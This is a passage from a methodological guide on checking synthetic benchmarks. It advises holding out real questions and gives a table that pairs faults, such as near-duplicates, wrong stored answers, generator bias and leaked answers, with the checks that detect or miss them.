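The developer should keep this sample out of the seed data, the generator's prompts and any tuning. Otherwise the generated set may match the sample only because the developer fitted it to those questions, and it may not match other real questions. With 100 real questions, the developer can use 50 as seeds and hold out the other 50 until the benchmark is finished. Comparing the two halves also shows how much real samples differ by chance.

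### Matching faults to checks

The table lists these measures and the checks from earlier sections. The last column lists checks that a benchmark can pass despite having the fault.

| Fault | Check that detects it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that should be related are independent | Boosted-tree classifier trained on real and generated rows | Comparing one column at a time, or a linear classifier |
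| Rare values are missing | Listing real values that never appear in the generated set | Nearest-neighbour precision |
| The mix of questions is unrealistic | Total variation distance from a sample of real questions | Validity rate, or expert review of single items |
| Many items are near-duplicates | Vendi score | Nearest-neighbour precision, and sometimes recall |
| A stored answer is wrong | Recomputing it from the records, or tracing evidence for every clue | Real-versus-generated classifier, or a solver that shares the generator's mistakes |
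| A question has a second valid answer | Searching for rival answers | A judge that checks only the stored answer |
| Questions are easier than real ones | Comparing agents' success rates on both sets | Ranking agreement, or experts' preferences |
| Filtering has fitted the test to one solver's weaknesses | Testing new agents on a random sample set aside before filtering | Validity rate |
| The test favours its generator | Comparing the generator's lead over other models on its own test and on a human-made one | Ranking agreement among models that did not write the test |
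| Models know the answers from memory | Closed-book test | Vendi score, or real-versus-generated classifier |
| Answers have leaked onto the web | Searching agents' trajectories for copies of the test | Closed-book test |
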